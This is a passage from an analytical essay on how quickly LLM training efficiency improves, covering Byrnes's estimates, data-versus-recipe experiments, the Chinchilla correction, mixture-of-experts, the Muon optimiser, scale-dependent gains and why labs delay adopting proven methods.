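Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the agreement between three of the estimates above (8 months per halving, 4x a year and 3x a year) is a coincidence. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training large language models, sorts the improvements since 2018 by type and concludes that better learning algorithms account for a small part of them.

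Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data, have raised efficiency by less than 10x since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. The largest is mixture-of-experts, at 2x or perhaps 3x. Five other well-known changes together come to less than 1.5x, and Byrnes allows another 2x for tricks that nobody has measured properly.

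Engineering for particular chips can improve efficiency perhaps 20x over a careless first version, but utilisation cannot exceed 100%, which limits the gains. Much of this work only offsets new problems. Suppose a company's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it connects more chips, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company may record a 1.5x gain, while an outsider sees a larger cluster running at the same utilisation as before. Counting both the larger cluster and the 1.5x counts the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's 4x includes a lot of this kind of gain.

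Byrnes argues that the 2024 study's method counts the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales as new progress. If the Transformer beat the older LSTM design by some factor at the scale of 2018, and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, the method would report a 10x improvement over those seven years even if nobody had invented anything in between. This argument rests on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. A commenter on Byrnes's post doubted that the method makes this mistake, since the data include models of different sizes from the same years, which should let a fit separate the effects of size and date. But the commenter conceded that size and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Anson Ho has since accepted that scale-dependence and better data probably explain much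 of the measured progress.

Another commenter argued that Byrnes had omitted too much, because the experiments behind the small total covered only six of the field's more than 40 innovations. One of those left out, the Muon optimiser, might be worth 2x by itself. After such comments, Byrnes raised the estimate for learning algorithms from 3x–5x to 10x. Such a big revision after a few days of discussion suggests that the figure could rise again.

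As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6x of this, learning algorithms for 5x, engineering for 2.5x and better data for 8x. Byrnes chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that the breakdown is possible.

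Byrnes concludes that if labs have found less than a 10x improvement from better algorithms after so many years of well-funded work, they were probably close to the best available methods for most of that time. This would support Christiano in his dispute with Yudkowsky. But the rate of discovery would also be low if large improvements existed and nobody had found them.

### Testing data against model recipes

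Patel and Han tried to measure directly how much of the efficiency gain came from data and how much from algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public collection of training text and one published recipe for building and training a model, with the recipes running from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, with budgets from 1e17 to 1e19 FLOP, sizing each model to suit its budget. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

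At 1e19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was worth a 12.0x increase in compute, or 1.51x a year. Switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth 3.7x, or 1.24x a year.

A new recipe does not seem to need new data to work. Across all 49 combinations of recipe and data, adding a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings from recipes and data do not multiply. Patel and Han measured the joint gain at 1.57x a year, which compounds to about 15x over six years, well short of the 44x from multiplying the separate gains of 12.0x and 3.7x.

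Even the paper's largest runs used at least ten million times less compute than the largest frontier runs, and the authors expect this to distort both sides of the comparison. Methods that help mainly at large scale or with long texts would show little benefit in such small runs. Clean data may also help a small model more, because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model can train on a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Heavy filtering could even harm a frontier model by leaving so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times.

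The study's design also limits its results. Patel and Han carefully tuned only the learning rate, and the results depend on which recipe and dataset they chose for each year. Some newer entries did worse than older ones. For example, the Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents and legal opinions, scored well below the simpler web text of 2019, probably because the benchmarks reward ordinary English prose. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text written by paid experts, which labs now spend heavily on. Most of the newer datasets are better selections from the same scrape of the internet, so this source of gains will eventually run out.

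The experiment is still the best public evidence that data has contributed a large share of the gains, at least for small models. A lab's data could be a more lasting advantage than its algorithms if rivals find data harder to copy. Public research could then keep up with the frontier in algorithms but still fall behind in efficiency.

### What a yearly rate can show

If efficiency triples every year, today's methods need three times as much compute as next year's for the same result, and nine times as much as those of the year after. That rate is consistent with either labs searching efficiently, since they keep finding gains, or labs leaving an enormous amount of potential improvement unused.

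To estimate the efficiency gap, we also need to know the waiting time. Suppose efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, and every gain enters frontier training W years after a lab could first have used it. If the gains multiply and the rate is steady, the lab always trails the best usable methods by a factor of r^W.

| Gain per year | Gap if gains wait 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
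| 1.3x | 1.07x | 1.3x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.3x | 3x | 9x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 10x | 100x |

If efficiency improves 3x a year, the twofold improvement that Christiano called normal corresponds to a wait of about seven and a half months. At Byrnes's figure of 30% a year for learning algorithms, even a two-year wait leaves a lab only 1.7x behind. Large unused gains from known algorithms would therefore require either a higher rate than Byrnes's or very long waits.

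The formula leaves out undiscovered methods, which could add any amount to the gap. A slowdown in progress wouldn't show that ideas had run out, because labs might instead have moved their researchers to other work.

### Model size against data: Kaplan to Chinchilla

The clearest known case of wasted compute began in January 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that, as training compute C increases, the number of parameters grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. A lab with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found exponents close to 0.5 for both, so the same lab should make the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times larger.

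DeepMind could compare the two approaches directly. Its model Gopher had been built in the older style, with many parameters and little text, and the new model, Chinchilla, used a similar amount of compute. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has one term for the loss caused by limited model size and another for the loss caused by limited data. Its published constants give the following values, with compute calculated as 6 × N × D:

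| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0e23 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9e23 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Hypothetical | 35 billion | 700 billion | 1.5e23 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Most of Gopher's reducible loss came from a shortage of data. The hypothetical model in the last row would have matched Gopher's loss with about 3.4 times less compute. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2x to 4x for the largest models of their time, and is close to the 3.7x that Gundlach and colleagues use.

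The mistake came from small experiments that were all biased in the same direction. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers the network can process. These make up much of a small model but very little of a large one, so leaving them out made the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it did. The researchers also gave every run a warm-up of the same length, during which the learning rate rises gradually. This took up much of a short run, so small compute budgets seemed to favour tiny models trained for many steps, which also exaggerated how quickly the best size grows.

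Hoffmann and colleagues instead blamed the way the earlier team lowered the learning rate towards the end of training. In 2024 Porian and colleagues reproduced the old result, corrected it step by step, and found that changing how the learning rate was lowered was not essential to the correction. DeepMind had therefore found a better rule without fully understanding what was wrong with the old one.

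For 26 months, following the best published advice wasted a factor of two to four in compute on the largest runs. Byrnes suggests that the error lasted because it did not cost much until training runs became very large, and because finding it was expensive (DeepMind trained over 400 models to do so). The first reason supports the view that competition closes such gaps quickly, because DeepMind corrected the advice fairly soon after the correction became valuable. But in 2020 GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so the error was costing money for most of the period.

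Labs adopted the Chinchilla rule quickly once the evidence existed. Chinchilla was a leading model, Meta's LLaMA was released in February 2023 with far more training text per parameter than GPT-3, and Google reported in May 2023 that its own tests for PaLM 2 had confirmed the rule. Labs have since deliberately trained on much more data than the rule recommends. Patel and Han note that frontier models may use up to 100 times more data per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run for years afterwards. Such a model looks inefficient by training compute alone, but it saves the lab money overall.

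### Mixture-of-experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This means the model can have a very large number of parameters but use only modest computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 specialised experts in most layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that all tokens share.

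Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed the basic idea of mixture-of-experts models in 1991. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it in LSTM language models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google's Switch Transformer provided stronger evidence for modern designs in January 2021, pretraining up to seven times faster than a standard model on the same hardware. That December, Google described GLaM, which outperformed GPT-3 on average and took about a third as much energy to train.

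Google then trained its next flagship, PaLM, without experts, and announced it in April 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, may have been the first leading model to use the method, but that is only a rumour, which Ho and colleagues also mention. Google confirmed that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture-of-experts model in February 2024. The wait after the Switch Transformer was therefore two years if the rumour is true and three if it isn't. Counting from 2017, it was six or seven years.

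*Switch Transformers* names complexity, communication costs and unstable training as the obstacles to adoption. Experts sit on different chips, so the system has to send tokens between them, and some experts sit idle if too many tokens go to the same few. *The Price of Progress* adds that experts may need a minimum size to be useful, and finds that ordinary models remain more cost-effective at the lowest levels of accuracy. For part of the delay, then, the method was not yet worth using. It is hard to explain the whole delay this way, because Google already had GLaM, a working large-scale model with experts, and still built PaLM as an ordinary model.

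Mixture-of-experts also kept improving after labs adopted it. Amodei credited DeepSeek with pushing the method further than anyone had before, almost eight years after Shazeer's paper. A single adoption date leaves out these later improvements, since a lab that used the method in 2023 had yet to get much of the gain.

### The Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the procedure that determines how to change a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The standard one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon adjusts the change to a whole matrix of parameters at once, evening out its size across directions so that a few do not dominate. Researchers tried related updates on neural networks as early as 2015.

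Keller Jordan, an independent researcher at the time, introduced Muon in October 2024 in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as quickly as possible. In February 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that it had trained a model with 16 billion parameters using Muon, after two adjustments to make it work at larger sizes. Moonshot found that Muon needed about 52% of the compute that AdamW did. In July 2025 Moonshot released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 and Zhipu AI released GLM-4.5, both trained with Muon.

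For Kimi K2, Moonshot also had to add a safeguard to keep values in the model's attention calculations from growing too large. With it, the company trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss. In nine months, Muon had gone from a hobbyist contest to use in one of the strongest models with public weights. It is unknown whether the closed American labs used it earlier, later or not at all.

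### Comparing the waits

| Method | First proposal | First convincing evidence | First known use in a leading model | Wait after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal growth of model and data | March 2022, correcting a rule of January 2020 | March 2022 | Chinchilla, March 2022 | None |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | Switch Transformer, January 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 (rumoured); Gemini 1.5, February 2024 (confirmed) | 2 to 3 years |
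| Muon | October 2024; related methods from 2015 | February 2025 | Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, July 2025 | 5 months |

Each method probably improved efficiency by a factor of two to four, so the size of the gain does not explain why some took longer to be adopted than others. Ease of adoption explains more of the difference. The new balance between model size and data required no new software, and one optimiser can replace another with few other changes, whereas mixture-of-experts changes how the whole system distributes its work. Competition may also have mattered, since Muon arrived after spending and rivalry had increased greatly. Three cases are too few to separate these causes.

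The choice of cases also makes waits look shorter than they are, because such a list includes only adopted methods. Suppose working methods wait four years on average, with the same chance of adoption every month. Two years after a batch of them appears, labs have adopted about 39%, after an average wait of 11 months. Someone who looked only at the adopted methods would conclude that the average wait is under a year.

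Because labs keep some methods secret, these dates can overstate or understate how long an idea waited. A closed lab may have used Muon before Kimi K2 appeared, which would make the true wait shorter than five months. Or its researchers may have known a similar method for years without using it, which would make the wait longer.

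## Proving that an improvement works at full scale

A lab normally tests an idea on a small model, repeats the test on larger ones, and uses the idea in a final run only if the gain persists. Each larger test costs more and can reveal problems that the smaller ones missed. This process caused part of the delay in adopting methods such as mixture-of-experts.

### One idea's path to a final run

Most of this path is public for Hyper-Connections, an idea Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal and otherwise passes that signal on unchanged. Hyper-Connections replace that signal with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them at every layer. This adds little arithmetic and lowers the loss.

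Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek tried the idea on a 27-billion-parameter model (*mHC*, 2025), and the loss suddenly rose about 12,000 steps into the run. The learned mixing could amplify the signal a little at each layer, and these gains multiplied to a peak of about 3,000-fold. Such a fault is easy to miss in a shallow test model. If each layer amplified the signal by 14%, for example, 12 layers would amplify it about fivefold, but 60 layers about 2,600-fold.

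The unstable model still finished training and beat the standard design on all eight benchmarks, so a lab that looked only at final scores might have approved it for a larger run. Xie and colleagues forced each layer to mix the signals using weighted averages that preserve their total, which cut the peak amplification to about 1.6 times. In tests at 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the advantage over the standard design shrank only slightly with size, and at 27 billion the final loss was 0.021 lower.

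The parallel signals also give the chips more data to move, so training took 6.7% longer even after the team wrote special software. With that overhead, a method that cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 1.1 would speed up training by only about 3%.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then used the corrected method in V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1e25 FLOP. The idea needed a mathematical correction, new software and about two years to get from its first paper to a final training run of this size.

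### Noise and badly tuned baselines

Small tests often go wrong in less dramatic ways, because even a large efficiency gain changes the loss very little. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that if loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.05, a 2% error in the loss becomes a 40% error in the estimated compute.

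*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) ignored loss improvements smaller than 0.003 when tuning its models. For a model with a loss of 3.26, that threshold corresponds to about 2% of compute at the same exponent. A gain of 1.02x is therefore about the smallest that such a test would detect, and a lab trying to collect dozens of gains that size would have trouble telling which were real.

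A badly tuned baseline can cause much larger errors. Every training method has settings, called hyperparameters, that its user must choose, and the most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Many researchers compared their new optimisers with AdamW run with GPT-3's settings. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in those settings made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. A researcher who tuned a new optimiser but not AdamW could therefore report a 2x gain even if the new optimiser was no better.

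Small-scale tests of training data can mislead in a similar way. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a common practice in which one team picks the data using small models with fixed settings, and another then tunes the large model to suit it. They compared two versions of a web dataset that differed in how strictly duplicates had been removed. Slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed which version looked better.

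Rankings of 23 ways to prepare data differed greatly between a model with 125 million parameters and a carefully tuned model with 1 billion. When Wang and colleagues trained the small model with a very low learning rate, the correlation between the two rankings rose above 0.95. This fix requires almost no extra resources, so some of the efficiency lost to unreliable tests should be easy to recover. But they tested it only up to 1 billion parameters.

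### Do optimiser gains shrink in larger models?

In one of the most careful public comparisons of training methods, Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten other optimisers, including Muon, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and on one to eight times as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends. For the smaller models, they varied each setting in turn until no change helped. They measured each alternative's speedup as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the alternative used.

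Earlier papers had claimed speedups of 1.4x to 2x for most of these optimisers, but none exceeded 1.4x against a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones' speedup fell with model size, to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved the average benchmark score. A fitted trend predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Rankings could also change late in a run, when the learning rate falls, so a lab that stopped its tests early to save compute might pick the wrong optimiser.

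Qiu and colleagues disagree that the gain shrinks as models grow. They argue that the best settings change differently with model size for each optimiser, so settings carried over from small models can put a new optimiser at a disadvantage in large ones. Muon and two related optimisers kept a speedup of about 1.4x from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when settings were scaled by their rules, but the speedup quickly vanished when settings were scaled incorrectly. Wen and colleagues had also adjusted their settings for size, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked the adjustment with a full search only for AdamW.

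Later work hasn't settled whether Muon's advantage survives in larger models. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a fairly steady advantage of 1.4x to 1.7x as data per parameter grows, but that doesn't show what happens as models grow. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) cites one study that found gains of up to 2x and another in which the gain shrank as models grew.

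DeepSeek and Moonshot have since used Muon in models with more than a trillion parameters, which counts against the prediction that it would fall behind at 7 billion. But neither company has published a matching run with AdamW at that size, so the gain at full scale could be anywhere from slight to twofold. Careful researchers disagree this much about one of the most studied changes in the field, so a lab can easily misjudge a change that few people have studied.

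### Gains that grow or reverse

How much some improvements help depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured this by training Transformers and older LSTMs of increasing size on the same web text. They also trained a "retro" Transformer without four later refinements, such as newer ways of encoding the position of each word. The models had only about 2 to 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips.

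With an estimated floor of 1.9 subtracted, the loss fell with compute at an exponent of 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The later refinements to the Transformer therefore gave about the same gain at every size tested, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing. Going by these exponents, that advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

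Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, and combined them with other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts:

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6x | 12% |
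| Total | About 3,360x | 100% |

By this estimate, 88% of the progress came from two changes whose value depends on scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with only about 20% of algorithmic gains, because they modeled its advantage as the same at every scale.

The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, so the totals are very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485x to about 36,000x. Better settings for large LSTMs, which few people have looked for, could also narrow the gap. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every variation, so that conclusion is more secure than the totals themselves.

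The gain from mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2x gain, but *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. The studies disagree widely about its size, with one estimating 20x at 1e20 FLOP and the other 7x at 1e22 FLOP.

The Chinchilla rule is the best real example of a gain that small tests can miss. Its advantage over Kaplan's rule grows from about 1.0x at 1e19 FLOP to 1.2x at 1e20, 1.8x at 1e21 and 3.4x at 1e22, according to a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive. A lab that trained one model by each rule at 1e19 FLOP would have seen no difference.

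A change that helps small models can also hurt larger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. Small models learned more from most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained long enough. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

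This is not yet a reason for labs to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on the unfiltered version would start to give better results at about 1e30 FLOP, at least 10,000 times as much compute as most of Anthropic's 2026 models used. But the result shows that a lab can't assume a proven improvement will keep working as its training runs grow.

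### What a small lab would discard

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A method such as mixture-of-experts might be worth 1.1x in a run of 1e20 FLOP and 4x in a run of 1e25. If the gain grows by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute, that factor is

(4 ÷ 1.1)^(1/5) ≈ 1.29

The gain at 1e22 FLOP, two steps up from 1e20, is then 1.1 × 1.29², or about 1.8x. The table gives the other values, along with the cost of one run at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

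| Compute of the run (FLOP) | Gain from the method | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 1e19 | 0.85x | $22 |
| 1e20 | 1.1x | $220 |
| 1e21 | 1.4x | $2,200 |
| 1e22 | 1.8x | $22,000 |
| 1e23 | 2.4x | $220,000 |
| 1e24 | 3.1x | $2.2 million |
| 1e25 | 4.0x | $22 million |

A lab that tested the method at 1e19 FLOP would conclude that it was harmful. At 1e20 FLOP, the lab would see a gain of 10%, which is smaller than the errors that poor tuning can cause. If the lab's largest planned run was only 1e21 FLOP, dropping the method might be sensible, since a 1.4x gain may not justify months of engineering. A lab planning a run of 1e25 FLOP would miss a 4x gain if it dropped the method.

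But the frontier lab can afford to test at several scales, which may clearly show a gain that one small test would miss. It could run the method and a baseline at 1e20, 1e21 and 1e22 FLOP for about $50,000, or $2.5 million if it tried 50 settings for each. It would see the gain rise from 1.1x to 1.4x to 1.8x and could extrapolate to larger runs. DeepMind found the Chinchilla rule in much the same way, by fitting trends to hundreds of smaller runs.

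The projection's accuracy depends on the tuning, however. If the lab tests only at 1e20 and 1e21 FLOP and gets the growth factor wrong by 7%, its estimate for 1e25 could be anywhere from 3.0x to 5.2x, which is still good enough to justify a larger test. But a lab that made the scaling mistake Qiu and colleagues describe would see the gain shrink with size and would probably abandon the method.

Testing close to full scale removes most of the problem. In Davidson's example, a run with a tenth of the final compute would show a 3.1x improvement, compared with 4x at full scale. But a lab can afford few tests of that size.

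### How many ideas a lab can test

Labs spend most of their research compute on work other than final runs. Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, but the exact share depends on an assumption. Press reports said that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded another $1 billion as that year's share of research compute costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the total $5 billion. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be 8%, so most of the spending would still have gone to other work.

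Denain and Wu point out that MiniMax's higher share is due in large part to its video models. Without them, the share would be at least 12%, close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai.

Epoch AI counts the large trial runs that prepare for a final run as experiments, so the roughly $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final runs includes its larger-scale tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that money went to testing ideas.

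Suppose a lab has $1 billion a year for testing ideas. At the costs in the table, that would buy about 45,000 runs of 1e22 FLOP, 450 runs of 1e24, or 45 runs of 1e25. If each idea needs ten runs for tuning and comparison, the lab can test 4,500 ideas at 1e22 FLOP but only four or five at 1e25. It can afford to try almost every plausible idea that shows its value in small runs. If ideas show their value only near full scale, the lab can test just a few of them and has to choose which ones mostly by judgement.

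Smaller companies can hardly take part at that level. MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in a year, enough for about six runs of 1e25 FLOP with nothing left for other work. Competition from such companies can help close gaps in methods that work at small scale, but closing gaps in methods that help only in large runs depends mostly on the few labs with the most compute.

Forethought argues that growing budgets also make scale-dependent methods easier to discover, because in larger experiments their advantage starts to outweigh poor tuning. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built version tried today would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly overlook it.

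### The risk of a failed run

Even after good tests, the final run may fail. Suppose a lab is about to spend $1 billion on a run and can add a new method with a compute-efficiency gain of g. The method has a probability p of ruining the run, in which case the lab loses everything. Without the method, the lab is certain to get $1 billion worth of training. With it, the lab gets the equivalent of g billion dollars' worth with probability 1 − p, and otherwise nothing. On average, the method is worth adopting if

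(1 − p) × g > 1, or p < 1 − 1/g

| Gain | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1.02x | 2% |
| 1.1x | 9% |
| 1.4x | 29% |
| 2x | 50% |
| 4x | 75% |

The dispute over how large a gain the Muon optimiser gives affects whether a lab should adopt it. If the lab saw a 15% chance of failure, it should reject Muon if it believed the gain was 1.1x but accept it if it believed the gain was 1.4x.

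If a model trained with twice the effective compute would be only slightly better, the improvement may not justify risking the whole model. A lab can instead use the gain to save money. It would spend $500 million on a model of the planned quality and, if that failed, $1 billion on a second attempt with the old method. If the first attempt fails with probability p, the expected cost is $500 million + p × $1 billion, which is below $1 billion whenever p is below 50%. The limit is the same, but a failure now delays the model by months instead of leaving the lab without it. A lab in a close race may find that delay unacceptable.

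Failure also rarely destroys a whole run. If the lab notices the problem after a fifth of the run and spends the remaining money on the old method, it can accept up to a 33% chance of failure for a 1.1x gain, rather than 9%, and up to 83% for a 2x gain, rather than 50%.

Epoch AI suggests that frontier labs may prefer proven recipes because a failed run costs them so much more. The formula only partly supports this. The potential gain grows with the size of the run along with the potential loss, so the limit is the same for a $10 million run as for a $1 billion run. Size should make a lab more cautious only if it wouldn't have enough money, chips or time for a second attempt.

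A lab also needs much more evidence to show that a small gain is safe enough than to show that a large one is. Suppose it judged the risk only from large trial runs of 1e25 FLOP each, none of which failed. For a 1.1x gain, which would save $91 million, it would need 32 runs, costing about $700 million, to be 95% confident that the chance of failure was below 9%. For a 2x gain, which would save $500 million, it would need only five runs, costing about $110 million, to be as confident that the chance was below 50%. Real labs also learn from smaller runs and from understanding how a method can fail, as DeepSeek did with Hyper-Connections. But the comparison suggests that risk is a good explanation for unused gains of a few per cent and a poor one for an unused 2x gain that has been well tested.

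This reasoning fails if the lab doesn't know how large the gain is. When small tests make a large gain look small, the lab may reject the method as too risky. Suppose Davidson's method has a 20% chance of ruining a run. A lab that had tested it only at 1e20 FLOP would estimate the gain at 1.1x and reject the method, although the true gain of 4x would justify a risk of up to 75%.

Past cases give some reason to think this is uncommon. The Transformer was by far the largest scale-dependent gain, yet Gundlach and colleagues measured an advantage of nearly 8x for the modern version even at about 1e15 FLOP, a scale that costs less than a cent today. The Chinchilla rule looked worthless in single small tests, but a series of tests revealed its value. However, both of these methods succeeded, and there would be no record of a method that nobody tried at a large enough scale.

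The most worrying case is a method that has no effect until models reach a certain size, because small runs would show no trend to project. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks may be partly like this, though it calls the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. A model too weak to solve any of the problems has no successes to learn from. If Forethought is right, a lab that had tried the technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop what became one of the largest improvements of recent years.

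## Engineering time and the difficulty of large training runs

After a method passes its tests, engineers still have to add it to the software that trains the next model. At a frontier lab, that software runs a single calculation on thousands of chips for months, and few people know it well enough to change it safely. A method that misses one large run may also have to wait a year for the next.

### What a large run demands

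In a small test, a researcher can often fit the whole model on one machine and write the new method in a few lines. A frontier model is too big for that, so engineers split its parameters and training text across a cluster, and the chips exchange partial results throughout every training step. A new method may need to combine numbers stored on different chips. AdamW avoids this problem because it updates each parameter separately, but Muon works on a whole matrix at once, so engineers have to write code that gathers the pieces without delaying the rest of the training step.

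The chips also break down. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, a family of models with public weights, describes how often this happened. The largest model trained on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and during one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times. Staff had planned 47 of the stops, for example to update firmware, but the other 419 were unexpected. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled almost all of them, and significant work by engineers was needed only three times. The cluster spent more than 90% of the period on useful training.

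That is one unexpected stop every 3.1 hours. With the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. If each stop took 15 minutes, including repeated work, Meta's cluster would lose 8% of its time and the larger one about half. Training software that was good enough for one generation of models can therefore be inadequate for the next, and engineers then have to rebuild it before they can add anything new.

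OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said in a recorded conversation that the team could not have trained the model on exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. The run needed more compute than any one of OpenAI's clusters could supply, so the team had to train across several. It also had to change how the system tracked the model's state (its current parameters and the optimiser's records).

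Work on GPT-4.5 started about two years before its release, because OpenAI expected a much larger cluster to become available. According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, a summary of the same conversation, the team spent those years running smaller experiments to find likely problems, agreeing on which changes to the model to include, and planning the whole system from the hardware up.

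The team was still debugging after the run began. Its members voted on the most likely cause of several faults that seemed unrelated, and the least popular answer turned out to be right. A rarely used part of the summation function in PyTorch, a standard software library, occasionally read the wrong part of memory, and fixing it removed all the symptoms. If the run had included a dozen more new methods, the team would have had to consider each of them as a possible cause.

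Repeating a large training run is much easier than doing it the first time. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, but team members estimated that five to ten could retrain GPT-4 with the software OpenAI had by then. Most of the engineering work goes into reaching a new scale for the first time, and a lab doing that has the least time for other improvements.

### A backlog of proven improvements

Suppose 20 proven improvements become available in a year and a lab's staff can integrate eight. They choose the best eight, and each of the other 12 is worth 1.03x. If those 12 combined perfectly, the unused gain would be

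1.03^12 ≈ 1.43x

On a $1 billion run, that is worth about $300 million. If this happens every year and the staff never return to the improvements they left out, the gap grows. But improvements overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of them together, the combined gain was about two-thirds of the sum of the separate gains, measured in logarithms. The last column of the table applies the same discount.

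| Years of backlog | Improvements left out | Unused gain if they combine perfectly | Unused gain with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 2 | 24 | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| 3 | 36 | 2.9x | 2.0x |

A shortage of engineers alone therefore leaves a moderate efficiency gap, which takes two or three years to reach 2x. The gap would probably grow more slowly in practice, because some unimplemented ideas become obsolete and engineers can return to others in a year with few good new ones.

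The lab could also hire more people. Each leftover change would save about $29 million on a $1 billion run, enough to pay 19 engineers for a year at $1.5 million each. But the number of changes a lab can make doesn't grow in proportion to its engineers, because the changes affect each other. Eight changes form 28 pairs, and 20 changes form 190. A lab doesn't have to test every pair, but when the loss jumps, its engineers have far more possible causes to check in a run with 20 changes than in one with eight.

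The gap can be much larger if the staff misjudge what an improvement is worth. Suppose one of the 12 unused improvements looked like a 1.03x gain in small tests but would give 4x in the final run. Their combined gain would then be 1.03^11 × 4, or about 5.5x. Ranking improvements one at a time also fails when they work only together. Moonshot had to add a safeguard to the attention calculations to train Kimi K2 with Muon. A lab that tested the two changes separately might have rejected Muon as unstable and the safeguard as pointless.

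The timing of training runs can matter more than the backlog. Suppose a lab starts pretraining a new model once a year and accepts no changes in the three months before each run. A method that becomes ready at a random time waits six months on average for the next deadline, then another three for the run to begin. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a nine-month wait leaves the lab 2.3x behind. If the lab started a run every three months instead, the average wait would be four and a half months and the gap would be 1.5x.

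### OpenAI's published losses

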